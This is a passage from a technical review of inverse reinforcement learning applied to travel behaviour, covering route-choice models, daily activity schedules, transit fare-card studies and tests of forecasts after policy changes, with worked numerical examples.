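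Nested recursive logit lets the amount of randomness differ between links, so removing one route need not make all the others more likely by the same proportion. Mai and colleagues give an example with six routes, three beginning with one road and three with another. When they remove the most popular route, the other two routes that begin with the same road each become 151 per cent more likely, and the three in the other group each become 93 per cent more likely. With recursive logit, all five would each become 81 per cent more likely.

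A real network has too many links to estimate a separate scale for each, so they used a formula,

$$\sigma_k=e^{\omega\cdot x_k}$$

where $x_k$ contains the link's travel time, its link size and its number of exits, and $\omega$ contains the weights to estimate. In Borlänge, choices were less random on links that had more exits or carried more traffic. Over 40 random divisions of the trips into estimation and test sets, the model with both nested choice and link size predicted routes best. It therefore matters for the inferred preferences how an analyst treats overlap, since each version attributes a different part of the same behaviour to the features.

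Tran and colleagues describe a more recent alternative, perturbed utility route choice, which works with the share of drivers on each road instead of probabilities of routes. For a given origin and destination, it finds the shares $x$ that maximise

$$u\cdot x-\Omega(x)$$

where $u$ contains the rewards of the roads and $\Omega$ is a penalty for concentrating traffic on a few of them. The shares must be consistent, so that everyone who enters a junction also leaves it.

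Suppose that the penalty for each road is its length in minutes times the square of its share. In the commuter network all routes are equally good, so only the penalty matters. If a share $h$ of drivers takes the 20-minute highway and the others cross the 12-minute bridge and divide equally between two 8-minute streets, the penalty is

$$20h^2+12(1-h)^2+2\times 8\Big(\frac{1-h}{2}\Big)^2=20h^2+16(1-h)^2$$

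This is smallest when $h$ is 44 per cent, which is between the one third that recursive logit predicts and the one half that would be right if the two streets were a single option. If the bridge took 18 minutes and the streets 2 minutes each, the highway's share would be 49 per cent. So the model adjusts for overlap without a separate correction, although the analyst still has to choose the form of the penalty.

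### A flexible reward for Shanghai taxis

In all these models of road choice, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, replaced the sum with a neural network and trained it by adversarial IRL. They used six days of GPS records from taxis carrying passengers in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They kept only the 24,470 trips of at least 15 links, because about 80 per cent of shorter trips followed the shortest path and all the models predicted shorter trips about equally well.

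The adversarial model predicted routes better than recursive logit and two models that choose from a list of five candidate routes. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network made little difference to the models that used a list, possibly because the list was too restrictive. Behaviour cloning and GAIL, which only copy behaviour, did slightly worse than the adversarial model.

Zhao and Liang then tested the models on destinations that were not in the training data. The adversarial model was still the best, even when it had learned from only 100 trips. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, behaviour cloning did much worse than the other models, but with 10,000 it did about as well as adversarial IRL. This supports the idea that a reward generalises from fewer examples than a copied policy, at least to new destinations on the same roads.

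It is less clear how the reward relates to drivers' preferences. Its most important feature by far was the shortest distance from the current link to the destination. But being near the destination in the middle of a trip benefits drivers only because less of the trip remains. Recursive logit represents this benefit in the value function, and its reward describes only the roads and turns. Zhao and Liang's reward can also contain part of the value function, as with potential-based shaping. The proof that adversarial IRL can separate the two does not apply here, because it requires the reward to depend only on the current state, and theirs also depends on the turn.

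The method still needed the distance features to work. Without them, turning a predicted route into a real one took 83 changes per 100 links instead of about 23, and the simulated taxis often drove in circles.

The other features had plausible effects. The reward was higher for main roads and for going straight, and left turns mattered more than right turns. Drivers in Shanghai keep to the right, so they usually wait longer to turn left. On the same data, living streets, where cars often have to drive slowly, were the most important feature in the recursive logit model. Neither model had travel time as a feature, so a driver who cared only about arriving quickly could have produced all these results.

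For the 50 drivers with the most trips, Zhao and Liang also let the network learn a description of each driver. The typical probability the model assigned to the routes they took rose by about 40 per cent, which suggests that drivers on the same roads have different habits or preferences. With 10,000 trips, the flexible model took about six hours to train, including one hour to prepare the features, compared with four minutes for recursive logit.

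### Planning for the whole world

Barnes and colleagues estimated rewards for the Google Maps road network, which has about 200 million states. They used 110 million training trips and 10 million test trips from a two-week period. An average car trip lasted 13 minutes and used about 100 road segments.

A reward function is more practical than a learned policy at this scale because Google can compute the reward of each road once, store it and use a fast search to find the best route for any request. A learned policy would have to be evaluated at every step of every request.

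To make training possible, the researchers divided the world into regions and estimated a separate reward for each. They also compressed the map in two ways. If a road segment has only one exit, the driver has no decision to make, so they merged it with the next segment. They split junctions with unusually many exits into several smaller ones, because the computer would otherwise reserve memory for that many exits at every junction. Together, these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

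Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, limits how much of each route requires the soft Bellman equation. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary route finder computes the value of the best route to the destination from every road segment.
2. Starting from these values, the algorithm applies the soft Bellman equation $H$ times, which gives the probability of each action.
3. It follows these probabilities for $H$ steps from each point on the recorded trip, then takes the best route for the rest of the way.
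4. It compares the roads used by the recorded and simulated drivers, and adjusts the reward to bring them closer.

The algorithm amounts to the older methods of maximum margin planning when $H=0$, Bayesian IRL when $H=1$ and maximum entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited. In the commuter network, where the three routes are equally good, $H=1$ gives the highway a probability of one half. With $H=2$ the algorithm also accounts for the choice between the streets, and the highway's probability falls to one third.

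On the Google data, $H=10$ trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many routes nearby and approximate the rest. The accuracy gain was only a fraction of a percentage point, so it is weak evidence about how drivers think. The results give a stronger reason to use $H=10$ because it trains faster.

### What the accuracy gain counts

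The researchers report that the model improved route quality by 16 per cent for cars and 24 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds. They measured route quality as the share of test trips for which the model's best route was exactly the route driven. Worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent for cars, or about seven more trips in every hundred. The baseline was a hand-designed formula that adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. The figure for two-wheelers comes from nine metropolitan areas, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them.

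Exact matching is a strict test because a predicted route that differs from a 100-segment trip at one segment counts as wrong, just as a route through another part of town does. Overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, rose only from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent worldwide. Neither measure shows whether drivers would arrive sooner or be more satisfied with the new routes.

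The results from the nine areas show how much each kind of reward contributed. Receding horizon inverse planning produced all the learned rewards in the table.

| Reward | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
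| Local weights | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and local weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |

A local weight is a separate number for one move from one road segment to the next, and these weights make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. For cars, the neural network was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the hand-set penalties, and adding local weights raised accuracy by another 4.0 points.

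The measure also hides a weakness of local weights used alone. They matched more routes exactly than a weighted sum of features did, but they gave the routes people drove a far lower probability, with an average log-probability of −26.7 instead of −3.9. Combining them with the neural network raised the average to −2.9. A planner needs good probabilities to predict how traffic will divide between roads, although a navigation app needs only the best route.

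### Routes suggested by an app

The Google study used trips from people who were navigating with the app, so their routes reflect the app's suggestions as well as their own preferences.

Suppose 100 drivers have no preference between a highway and a bridge, and the app suggests the highway to all of them. Sixty follow the suggestion, and the other 40 split evenly between the two routes. The records show 80 drivers on the highway, so an analyst who overlooks the suggestions infers that drivers prefer it by log(80/20) = 1.39 units of utility, or about 14 minutes of travel time if each minute lowers utility by 0.1. If the company uses this estimate to improve its recommendations, the error will reinforce the app's bias towards the highway.

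The analyst could solve this problem by recording the suggestions, if they vary. If the app suggested each road to a random half of the drivers, 80 per cent of those told to take the highway would use it, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The log-odds of taking the highway would be 1.39 and −1.39 for the two groups. Because these average zero, the analyst would correctly infer that drivers have no preference between the roads and that a suggestion raises the log-odds of taking a road by 1.39. Barnes and colleagues list predicted travel time and fixed properties of the roads as features, but not which route the app suggested.

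However, drivers in the study did not simply follow instructions. The researchers considered choosing from the five or so routes Google Maps returns for a request, but rejected this partly because the list often didn't include the route people drove. These drivers may have known a better way or missed a turn.

A driver who follows all of a navigation app's suggestions may want to arrive quickly and believe that the app knows more about the traffic than she does. In that case, an analyst can learn that she trusts the app, but not whether she would mind crossing a bridge. Analysts can learn the most about a driver's own tastes from trips where she turns down a suggestion after seeing how long each route would take.

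Taxi records have a similar problem, since a passenger may tell the driver which way to go. The Pittsburgh drivers' long experience makes it more likely that they chose routes from their own knowledge, but also makes them less representative of other motorists.

### What 360 million parameters explain

Many of the largest local weights correct mistakes in the map. Barnes and colleagues found three examples by looking for the largest weights in each region. In Nottingham, the map showed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for it. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open where posts blocked the way, and the model learned a large penalty. The third example, in Syracuse, was a road that was sometimes closed. These weights reflect facts about the roads, which belong in the model of the environment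 and not in the drivers' reward.

The local weights are also not unique. Potential-based shaping can alter them without changing any choice of route, so even data on trips between every pair of places could not show which weights are right. Training favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so the weights it produces depend on this rule as well as on what drivers do.

This rule helps explain drivers' choices by making exceptions easier to find. The neural network represents what drivers generally do given a road's speed, surface and type, and a large local weight marks a place where they do something else. Someone who knows the area can then check whether the cause is a map error, a closure or something drivers dislike.

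Features do not always have the same effect in different places. When Barnes and colleagues used rewards trained in one of five cities to predict routes in another, accuracy usually fell. The largest drop was 9.1 per cent, for a reward trained in Barcelona and used in Syracuse, but rewards from Nottingham and Strasbourg predicted routes in Barcelona slightly better than Barcelona's own reward did. Barnes and colleagues attribute the losses to local preferences, though differences in road layout or map quality could also cause them.

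For a new road, the model has no local weight and relies on the features. For an existing road, the weight stays the same until someone estimates it again. If Spokane removed the posts, the app would keep steering drivers away from the road as if they disliked it.

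## What daily activities and transit use reveal about preferences

Models of route choice take the destination as given. To explain why a driver was going there, and why at that hour, an analyst also has to model the rest of the day. Researchers have tried this with time-use surveys, fare cards, phone records and travel diaries, though Tran and colleagues find less evidence for activities than for routes.

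### Why a day is harder to model than a route

Tran and colleagues use the example of a parent who takes a child to school, goes to work, buys groceries and returns home. If the drive home from work takes 20 minutes, and the shop is 10 minutes from work and 15 minutes from home, stopping there on the way adds only 5 minutes of driving. The stop therefore shows only that the groceries are worth about 5 minutes of driving or more to the parent. An analyst who models each trip separately will see 25 minutes of driving to and from the shop, and may conclude that the groceries are worth at least that much. A parent who had already gone home would need 30 minutes for the round trip, and might leave the shopping until the next day.

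The value of an activity therefore depends on what the person has already done and still has to do. Tran and colleagues write the state as

$$s_t=(\ell_t,\ t,\ b_t,\ h_t,\ c_n)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the location, $t$ the clock time and $b_t$ the time, money or energy left. The activities completed or still required are in $h_t$, and $c_n$ describes the circumstances of person $n$ and their household. The parent's day might look like this:

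| Time | Location | Already done | Still to do | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Home | Nothing | School run, work, shopping | Drive to school |
| 8:25 | School | School run | Work, shopping | Drive to work |
| 17:00 | Work | School run, work | Shopping | Drive to the shop |
| 17:40 | Shop | Everything | Nothing | Drive home |

Early choices also limit later ones. A parent who takes the bus to work will have no car for the shopping, so the state may need to include where the car is. Recording which of the 1,000 map squares the car is in would increase the earlier model's 384,000 states to 384 million. If two parents share the school run, each parent's choices also depend on the other's plans.

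In 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues extended recursive logit to this problem by treating a complete schedule as a route through a network of times, places and activities. Their model covers the choices of activity, location, timing and means of travel together. The analyst still has to specify the reward's features, and the network grows quickly as the state becomes more detailed.

### A day in five-minute steps

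Ziebart and colleagues made an early attempt in 2009, using one day from each of 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey. They sorted activities into 18 broad classes, estimated their model on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. They measured the result in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability the model assigns to a person's actual day.

| Model | Bits per day |
|---|---|
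| Every activity equally likely at every step | 1,200.9 |
| Markov model of switches between activities | 122.6 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 118.3 |

The first figure corresponds to 288 independent choices among 18 activities, one every five minutes. Most of the improvement on it comes from people's tendency to carry on with what they are doing. A typical day was about 20 times as probable under the IRL model as under the Markov model, but the typical probability of each step rose only from 74.4 to 75.2 per cent. The IRL model also used the time of day and personal details such as age and gender, whereas the Markov model applied the same switching probabilities all day. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from modelling people's goals.

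Ziebart and colleagues point out that models represent durations badly when they give a person the same chance of stopping an activity at every moment. Someone may brush their teeth for 90 seconds, give or take 15, but in such a model the durations would vary by nearly as much as their average.

Making the reward depend on the time of day hides some of this error, because most people start work at similar times. But the model will still predict that someone who starts at noon leaves at about the same time as everyone else. Pang's model of Japanese app users has the same weakness. It has separate weights for each half-hour, but its state does not include how long someone has been in a place.

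### Buses and subways in Shenzhen

On 26 December 2014, three new bus routes opened in Shenzhen, China. Two soon had more passengers than seats at times, while the third attracted fewer people. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Data-Driven Inverse Learning of Passenger Preferences in Urban Public Transits* that planners had considered how many people wanted to travel between places but not what passengers care about. The researchers tried to infer these preferences from three months of fare-card records, covering about 6 million trips on a normal working day.

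They divided the city into squares about a kilometre wide, and treated everyone who travelled between the same two squares during the same period, such as the morning rush hour, as a single decision-maker. The state was the passenger's square and the time to within five minutes, and an action was a bus route or subway line. They estimated the transition probabilities from the records, to allow for traffic delays. The reward was a weighted sum of four features:

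- the fare
- the travel time
- the minutes left before 9 a.m., when people usually have to be at work
- the average number of routes that passengers would still take before the end of the trip.

For one such group, the model had 638 states and 80 actions. It reproduced the recorded choices better than both apprenticeship learning and a version of maximum entropy IRL that assumed optimal choices. Wu and colleagues report the model's fit but not its weights, so a planner can't learn from the paper how much extra time passengers would accept to avoid a transfer.

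The model fitted best with a discount factor near zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that passengers tend to judge an option by their present situation, because the future is hard to predict. But the model's fourth feature, the number of routes still to take, already describes the future. A passenger who avoids the subway because it would mean changing to a bus later is planning ahead, yet a model with a discount factor of zero can explain the choice through this feature.

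Lowering the discount factor also changes what the method matches, because it discounts the recorded features too. At zero, the method uses only the first choice of each trip. Wu and colleagues noted in their simulations that a low discount factor can make errors in later states seem unimportant. The result is therefore weak evidence that passengers are short-sighted.

The reported best value for the softmax scale $\sigma$ was about 6. But choices depend only on the weights relative to $\sigma$, so a complete search over the weights should fit equally well at any scale. The differences in fit probably reflect the search method rather than how consistently passengers choose.

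Another problem, which matters for planning new routes, is that the algorithm values a stop by the average value of its options, weighted by how often passengers choose them, instead of using the soft Bellman equation. Suppose a stop has one bus route worth −1, and the city adds a slower one worth −2. With $\sigma=1$, 73 per cent of passengers would take the faster bus, and the value of the stop would fall from −1 to −1.27. The soft Bellman equation instead raises the value to −0.69, because the slower bus will sometimes suit a passenger better. A planner using Wu and colleagues' method could therefore wrongly predict that fewer passengers will use a stop after a bus route is added.

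Treating a group as one decision-maker provides more data but hides differences within the group. *Group Effect Enhanced Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Individual Travel Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead models each passenger individually, using information from similar passengers. In a case study of a public transport fare discount, its method learned individual behaviour better than adversarial IRL did. Because the method copies choices, this result shows that it predicts behaviour better but does not reveal passengers' preferences.

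### Phone traces and travel surveys

Fare cards show how people travelled but not what they did on arrival. In 2024 Song and colleagues used phone-signal records to model activities and travel together. Tran and colleagues report that Song's team tested whether their IRL method could recover a reward function and whether the result transferred to other settings.

Recovery tests usually use simulated people who fit the model's assumptions exactly, for example by gaining a fixed reward from each hour of shopping. Real people may shop only when they run out of food, in which case there is no fixed hourly reward to recover.

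Phone signals make this harder to notice because they locate people only roughly. One mast may cover a home, a school and a supermarket, so an hour nearby could be an errand or a visit to a friend. Tran and colleagues also note that little evidence shows how well Song and colleagues' model would predict responses to an actual change in transport policy.

Travel surveys record the purpose of each trip. *Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals’ daily activity schedules* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a large survey of residents to generate full-day schedules that depend on a person's circumstances. The paper reports that its model outperformed a discrete choice model and several imitation learning methods in reproducing behaviour, recovering rewards, generalising and computational efficiency. Tran and colleagues warn that such comparisons are fair only if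 all the models receive the same information. Otherwise, a flexible model may perform better because it has more inputs, even if it doesn't describe decisions better.

The survey covers only one day per person, so it can't show how one day affects the next. Suppose everyone shops every fifth day. On any given day 20 per cent of people shop, just as if everyone had a 20 per cent chance of shopping each day. If the shops close for a day, the people due to shop that day will go the day after, when 40 per cent of people will be shopping. An analyst who assumes independent daily choices will predict 20 per cent again. The model's state would have to include the number of days since each person's last shopping trip, which a one-day diary does not record.

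### A readable copy of a neural policy

Neural networks can represent complicated schedules, but nobody can read a person's priorities from thousands of network weights. Liang and colleagues addressed this problem using activity sequences from a travel survey in Singapore. They turned the learned policy into readable decision rules and examined the learned rewards over short and long horizons, as Tran and colleagues describe.

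The first technique is called policy distillation. The analyst takes the neural policy's probability for each action in many states, then trains a simpler model to reproduce those probabilities. The simpler model could be a softmax choice model with features such as the hour, the current activity and whether the person has children. One standard way to fit it is to find the weights $\beta$ that minimise

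$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{q_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the neural policy, $q_\beta$ is the copy and $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. Copying probabilities provides more information per state than fitting the survey directly. The survey may show only that one worker went home at five, while the network might give a 60 per cent chance of going home, 25 per cent of shopping and 15 per cent of staying at work. But if those probabilities are wrong, the copy will be wrong too.

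An analyst can use the copy's weights to compare groups, provided that the copy is flexible enough. Suppose the network predicts that parents are more likely than others to leave work at 5 p.m. but equally likely to leave at 7 p.m. The copy has one weight for the hour and one for being a parent, and all four combinations are equally common. The best copy then gives these probabilities of leaving:

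| | Neural policy | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Parents at 5 p.m. | 60% | 56% |
| Others at 5 p.m. | 40% | 44% |
| Parents at 7 p.m. | 80% | 84% |
| Others at 7 p.m. | 80% | 76% |

The copy understates the difference at 5 p.m. and adds a false one at 7 p.m. because it uses a single weight for parents at both times. The copy and the original still agree on the most probable action in every row, so counting identical predictions would give the copy a perfect score. Comparing the probabilities reveals the problem, and a separate weight for parents at each hour would fix it.

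A close match between the copy and the network is also weak evidence that the copy matches people. If the copy and the network predict the same action 95 per cent of the time, and the network predicts people's actions correctly 70 per cent of the time, the copy will be right between 65 and 75 per cent of the time.

The second technique compares the reward for an action with the total reward expected over the rest of the day. Suppose taking a child to school has a reward of −1 but allows a working day worth 6, for a total of 5. Staying at home has a reward of 1, and the rest of the day is then worth 2, for a total of 3. Judging by the immediate rewards, the parent seems to dislike the school run, but does it anyway because it leads to a higher total.

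Potential-based shaping can reverse the first of these conclusions. If it moves 3 units of reward to the school run from whatever follows it, the parent's choices stay the same, but the school run now has a reward of 2 and looks enjoyable. The difference in total reward between two schedules that begin and end in the same state is therefore more trustworthy than the short-term rewards.

Comparing total rewards between groups is less reliable. Adding 10 to the total reward of every possible day for workers would not change their choices, so a higher total for workers than for retired people would not show that workers have better lives.

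Tran and colleagues caution that a faithful copy describes the learned policy, not necessarily anyone's true utility. Its weights differ even from those of the learned reward, because a policy also reflects what people expect to do later. For example, parents may leave at five because childcare closes at half past. If it stayed open until seven, the weight on being a parent could change even if their preferences did not. The copy summarises behaviour as a reduced-form model does, although it resembles an economist's structural model.

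Instead of interpreting a network afterwards, an analyst can keep part of the reward readable from the start. Tran and colleagues propose

$$r(s,a)=\beta\cdot x(s,a)+g\big(z(s,a)\big)$$

where $x$ contains features that matter for policy, such as time and cost, and the neural network $g$ handles everything else. The analyst has to prevent $g$ from taking over the readable part. If $g$ can also use travel time, a weight of −0.1 per minute in $\beta$ fits exactly as well as a weight of zero with the same penalty inside $g$. Tran and colleagues suggest penalising overlap between the two parts or estimating them in stages.

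### Inferring who the traveller is

In 2025 Sun and colleagues used individual reward functions to guess people's personal characteristics. They selected 617 people from the 2017 Seattle-area survey who had at least two weekdays of GPS records, with an average of 19 trips each. The state included the hour, the current activity, whether that activity was the first of the day, and how many activities the person had done. Each hour, the person could stay or travel.

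The method used GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, at two stages:

1. GPT-4o read a person's travel diary and proposed 31 initial reward weights. During the search, it also received the 30 states where predicted and actual behaviour differed most, and suggested which weights to raise or lower.
2. GPT-4o then read the final weights and a description of the person's neighbourhood. It inferred the person's attitudes, the social pressure they felt and how much control they had over their travel, and finally guessed the characteristic.

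The table compares the results for the roughly 124 people in the test set with those from the best alternative method and from always guessing the most common group.

| Characteristic | Most common group | Best alternative | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52% | 65.3% | 85.5% |
| Age (three groups) | 74% | 74.2% | 86.3% |
| Household income (three groups) | 44% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
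| Employment (three groups) | 90% | 91.1% | 95.2% |

The improvement for gender is large, even with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The results for small groups are much less certain. For example, only about five people in the test set were 65 or older.

These results do not show that the reward weights describe what people want. Of the 31 weights, 24 are rewards for particular hours of the day. An hour passes whether the person stays or travels, so these weights have no effect on the predicted choices. The behavioural data therefore cannot determine their values, which depend on GPT-4o's guesses and on how the search runs. Because GPT-4o was given the diary, these weights could carry clues about a person's identity even if they do not reflect preferences.

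The model also leaves out the choice of what to do next. When a person travels, the model draws their next activity at random, weighted by how often they made each switch in the past. If a parent goes to work after the school run, the model treats leaving the school as the parent's choice, but it treats going to work rather than to a shop as part of the environment, so the reward cannot explain why the parent went to work.

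Sun and colleagues also tested how much the second stage contributed. When GPT-4o guessed gender directly from the weights, without first reasoning about beliefs, its accuracy fell from 85.5 to 71.8 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore depends on how GPT-4o interprets the weights. They acknowledge that they have nothing to check the inferred intentions and beliefs against, and suggest surveying people about their attitudes.

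Even correct personal details may not help much to predict where someone will go. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) finds that characteristics such as age and income are related to how people move, but add little once a person's earlier movements are known. These characteristics describe what similar people typically do, while the earlier movements already show the person's own routine. The study concludes that predicting people's next locations better is a weak reason to collect such information.

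## Testing whether recovered preferences predict responses to change

Most studies of routes and daily schedules test their models on trips made under the same conditions as the trips used to fit them. But a planner considering a toll or a new railway line needs to know what people will do when conditions change. Tran and colleagues recommend choosing a test that suits the claim, with harder tests for stronger claims.

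### Four levels of evidence

In each test, the analyst fits the model to some of the data and sets the rest aside to check its predictions.

| Data set aside | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen trips | The model predicts the behaviour of the same people on the same roads |
| All trips to certain destinations | The reward can be used to plan trips to new places on the same roads |
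| All trips in another city | The reward describes preferences that people in both cities share |
| All trips after an intervention, such as a new toll | The model can forecast responses to changes of that kind |

Test trips are easiest to predict when they are chosen at random, because the same travellers and destinations also appear in the data used to fit the model. If a commuter makes 200 identical trips and the analyst sets 40 aside, a table of past choices will predict all 40 correctly. Setting aside all of a traveller's trips is a fairer test of whether the model applies to other people. Tran and colleagues also advise measuring the amount of data in independent travellers or days, since 100,000 turns by 50 drivers still come from only 50 people.

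Testing a model on a new destination shows very little if that destination is one street away from a familiar one, so the analyst should also keep the surrounding roads out of the training data. Zhao and Liang's model of Shanghai taxis did well on new destinations, whereas the Google Maps rewards were usually less accurate when applied to another city.

To test a forecast of an intervention's effect, the analyst fits the model to data from before the intervention and predicts what people will do afterwards, without refitting. Refitting would mean fitting the model to the outcome it is supposed to predict. The forecast should also beat the prediction that behaviour will not change, which can be quite accurate if the intervention is small.

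A correct forecast may not show which reward function is right. In the commuter network, for example, the true reward and the shaped one gave the same forecast for the closure of South Street, so observing the commuters' response to it could not have shown which reward was wrong.

If no suitable intervention has happened, researchers can simulate one, along with travellers whose preferences they choose. This tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold for real travellers.

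### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past behaviour may disappear when a government changes its policy, because people adjust their decisions to the new policy. One of his examples was the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Firms could have mistaken a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products, and hired more workers. If a government then kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, firms would come to expect the higher prices and stop hiring extra workers in response.

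Suppose a bus company halves its fares on one randomly chosen day a month, and 130 people travel that day instead of the usual 100. Twenty of the extra 30 have brought forward a trip they would have made later that month, and the other 10 would not otherwise have travelled. If the company then halves its fares permanently, an analyst who relies on the past pattern will predict 130 passengers a day. The actual number will be about 110, because people will no longer have a reason to bring trips forward.

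An analyst with a reward function could predict how passengers respond when their expectation about tomorrow's fare changes. The passengers still dislike paying, and they still dislike travelling earlier than they need to, so the analyst puts the new expectation into the model and solves the forward problem again. Rawat and Rust cite Lucas's argument as part of the case for structural models.

But a reward function avoids Lucas's problem only if it correctly separates people's preferences from their circumstances. The Google Maps model's reward function did not do this for the blocked road in Spokane. Rawat and Rust warn that a misidentified structural model can fail in a new environment, just as a model that copies behaviour can. A policy may also change people's preferences, for example if people who try a new train come to enjoy reading on the way to work.

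### Forecasts compared with outcomes

One of the best-known tests used a simpler relative of IRL. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened in the San Francisco area in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues estimated how commuters weighed features such as travel time and cost when choosing between existing options such as cars and buses. They then described the planned trains by the same features and calculated how many people would choose them. According to McFadden's Nobel lecture, they forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of trips to work. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent. He acknowledged that they had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error.

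To forecast demand for a new travel option, a model has to predict which travellers it will attract. Suppose that 80 of 100 commuters drive and 20 take the bus, and that a new train is as good as the bus. A basic softmax model predicts that the train will draw drivers and bus riders in proportion to their numbers, giving it 17 per cent of commuters. If the train appeals only to people who already take the bus, it will attract half of them, and its share will be 10 per cent.

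McFadden's model treated each trip to work as a single choice. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) tested a dynamic discrete choice model, which covers decisions over many years and is closer to IRL. The Mexican government had begun paying families in randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to parents' decisions about schooling and having children, without using any data on how the paid families behaved after the payments began. They then used it to predict the effect of the payments.

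They could do this without having seen a school subsidy because children's wages already varied. In a simplified version, a family has other income $y$, a child who could earn $w$, and a subsidy $\tau$ if the child attends school. With $s=1$ for school and $s=0$ for work, the family's total income is

$$y+w(1-s)+\tau s=(y+\tau)+(w-\tau)(1-s)$$

The right-hand side is the income of an unsubsidised family with $\tau$ more in other income and a child who could earn $\tau$ less. For example, a family with 400 pesos in other income, a child who could earn 100 and a subsidy of 40 has 440 pesos if the child goes to school and 500 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with 440 pesos in other income and a child who could earn 60 has the same two options. If the two families have the same preferences, they should make the same choice.

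The predicted effects were close to those measured in the experiment. The government had chosen at random which villages received the payments, so comparing them with the other villages reliably measured the payments' effect. The Mexican study is therefore stronger evidence than a comparison of one city before and after a change, when other things may have changed too.

### New subway lines in Shenzhen

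IRL itself faced a similar test in Shenzhen, where three subway lines with 63 stations opened in 2016. Wu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Centric Urban Transit Evaluation and Planning*, used fare-card records from before each opening to forecast how many passengers the new stations would attract. They treated people travelling between the same two small areas as one decision-maker and proceeded in three steps:

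1. They used maximum entropy IRL to find a reward for each bus route or subway line at each place and time.
2. They trained a second model to predict these rewards from features such as the fare, travel time and number of transfers.
3. They added the new lines to the network, used the second model to estimate their rewards, and calculated how many passengers in each group would take them.

They compared this with two simpler approaches, one that used machine learning to predict passenger numbers directly and one that treated each whole trip as a single choice. The table shows the error in predicted passenger numbers as a percentage of the actual number. Lasso is a linear method that removes less useful features, and a random forest can represent more complicated relationships.

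| Type of model | Direct prediction | Single choice | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 43.4% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Lasso | 36.7% | 32.1% | 31.3% |
| Random forest | 33.1% | 31.5% | 19.8% |

An error of 19.8 per cent means the forecast for a station with 1,000 passengers would typically be wrong by about 200. That error was 37 per cent lower than the error of the best alternative without IRL. However, IRL with a linear second model did worst. All three IRL forecasts started from the same rewards, which reproduced the earlier trips almost perfectly. The large differences between the forecasts came from how the second model extended those rewards to lines nobody had used yet.

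Wu and colleagues assumed that preferences, the transition probabilities and the number of people making each journey would stay the same. Their forecast therefore left out any effect of the new lines on crowding or road traffic, as well as any trips people made only because the lines existed. They also compared forecast errors when choosing at least one setting, the point at which the algorithm stops. A planner forecasting before the lines opened could not do this, so the error in practice might be higher.

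### Serial fiction

Rawat and Rust cite the adversarial IRL study of serial fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) as another case in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted a treatment group's behaviour, but they give no figures for its accuracy. Lee, Sudhir and Wang's own summary, in *Selected Abstracts*, describes 15 months of reading and payment records and simulated changes in pricing, but does not mention an experiment. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the Shenzhen forecast, for which both predictions and outcomes are available.

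The same page describes a natural experiment that would make a good test. A fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series. Lee, Vineet Kumar and Sudhir found that moderate reductions could increase revenue, while drastic ones could reduce it because readers no longer needed to pay. An analyst could fit an IRL model to records from before the change and see whether it predicted both results.

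### When many travellers respond at once

A forecast for one traveller can treat traffic as fixed, but a forecast for a whole city usually has to include how drivers' choices change traffic. If many drivers leave a road because of a toll, that road becomes faster and some of them will return.

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a highway and a bridge. Each road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it, so with 500 drivers on each, both take 20 minutes. Each minute of driving has a reward of −0.1, and $\sigma=1$. The city then introduces a highway toll that drivers dislike as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. If travel times stayed the same, the softmax rule would leave 269 drivers on the highway.

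With 269 drivers, however, the highway would take 17.7 minutes and the bridge 22.3. Recalculating the choices with these times puts 369 drivers on the highway, which makes it slower again. Further rounds give 324, then 344, and the number eventually settles at 337. At that point the travel times lead to the choices and the choices lead to the same travel times, which economists call an equilibrium. In general, if $h$ is the highway's share of drivers, $t_H(h)$ and $t_B(h)$ are the two travel times and $c$ is the toll's cost in units of reward, the equilibrium satisfies

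$$\log\frac{h}{1-h}=-c+0.1\,\big[t_B(h)-t_H(h)\big]$$

The first calculation overstated the number of drivers leaving the highway by more than 40 per cent, even though it used the correct preferences. It also left out the effect on travel times. At equilibrium, the highway takes 18.4 minutes and the bridge 21.6, and the average trip is half a minute longer than before the toll.

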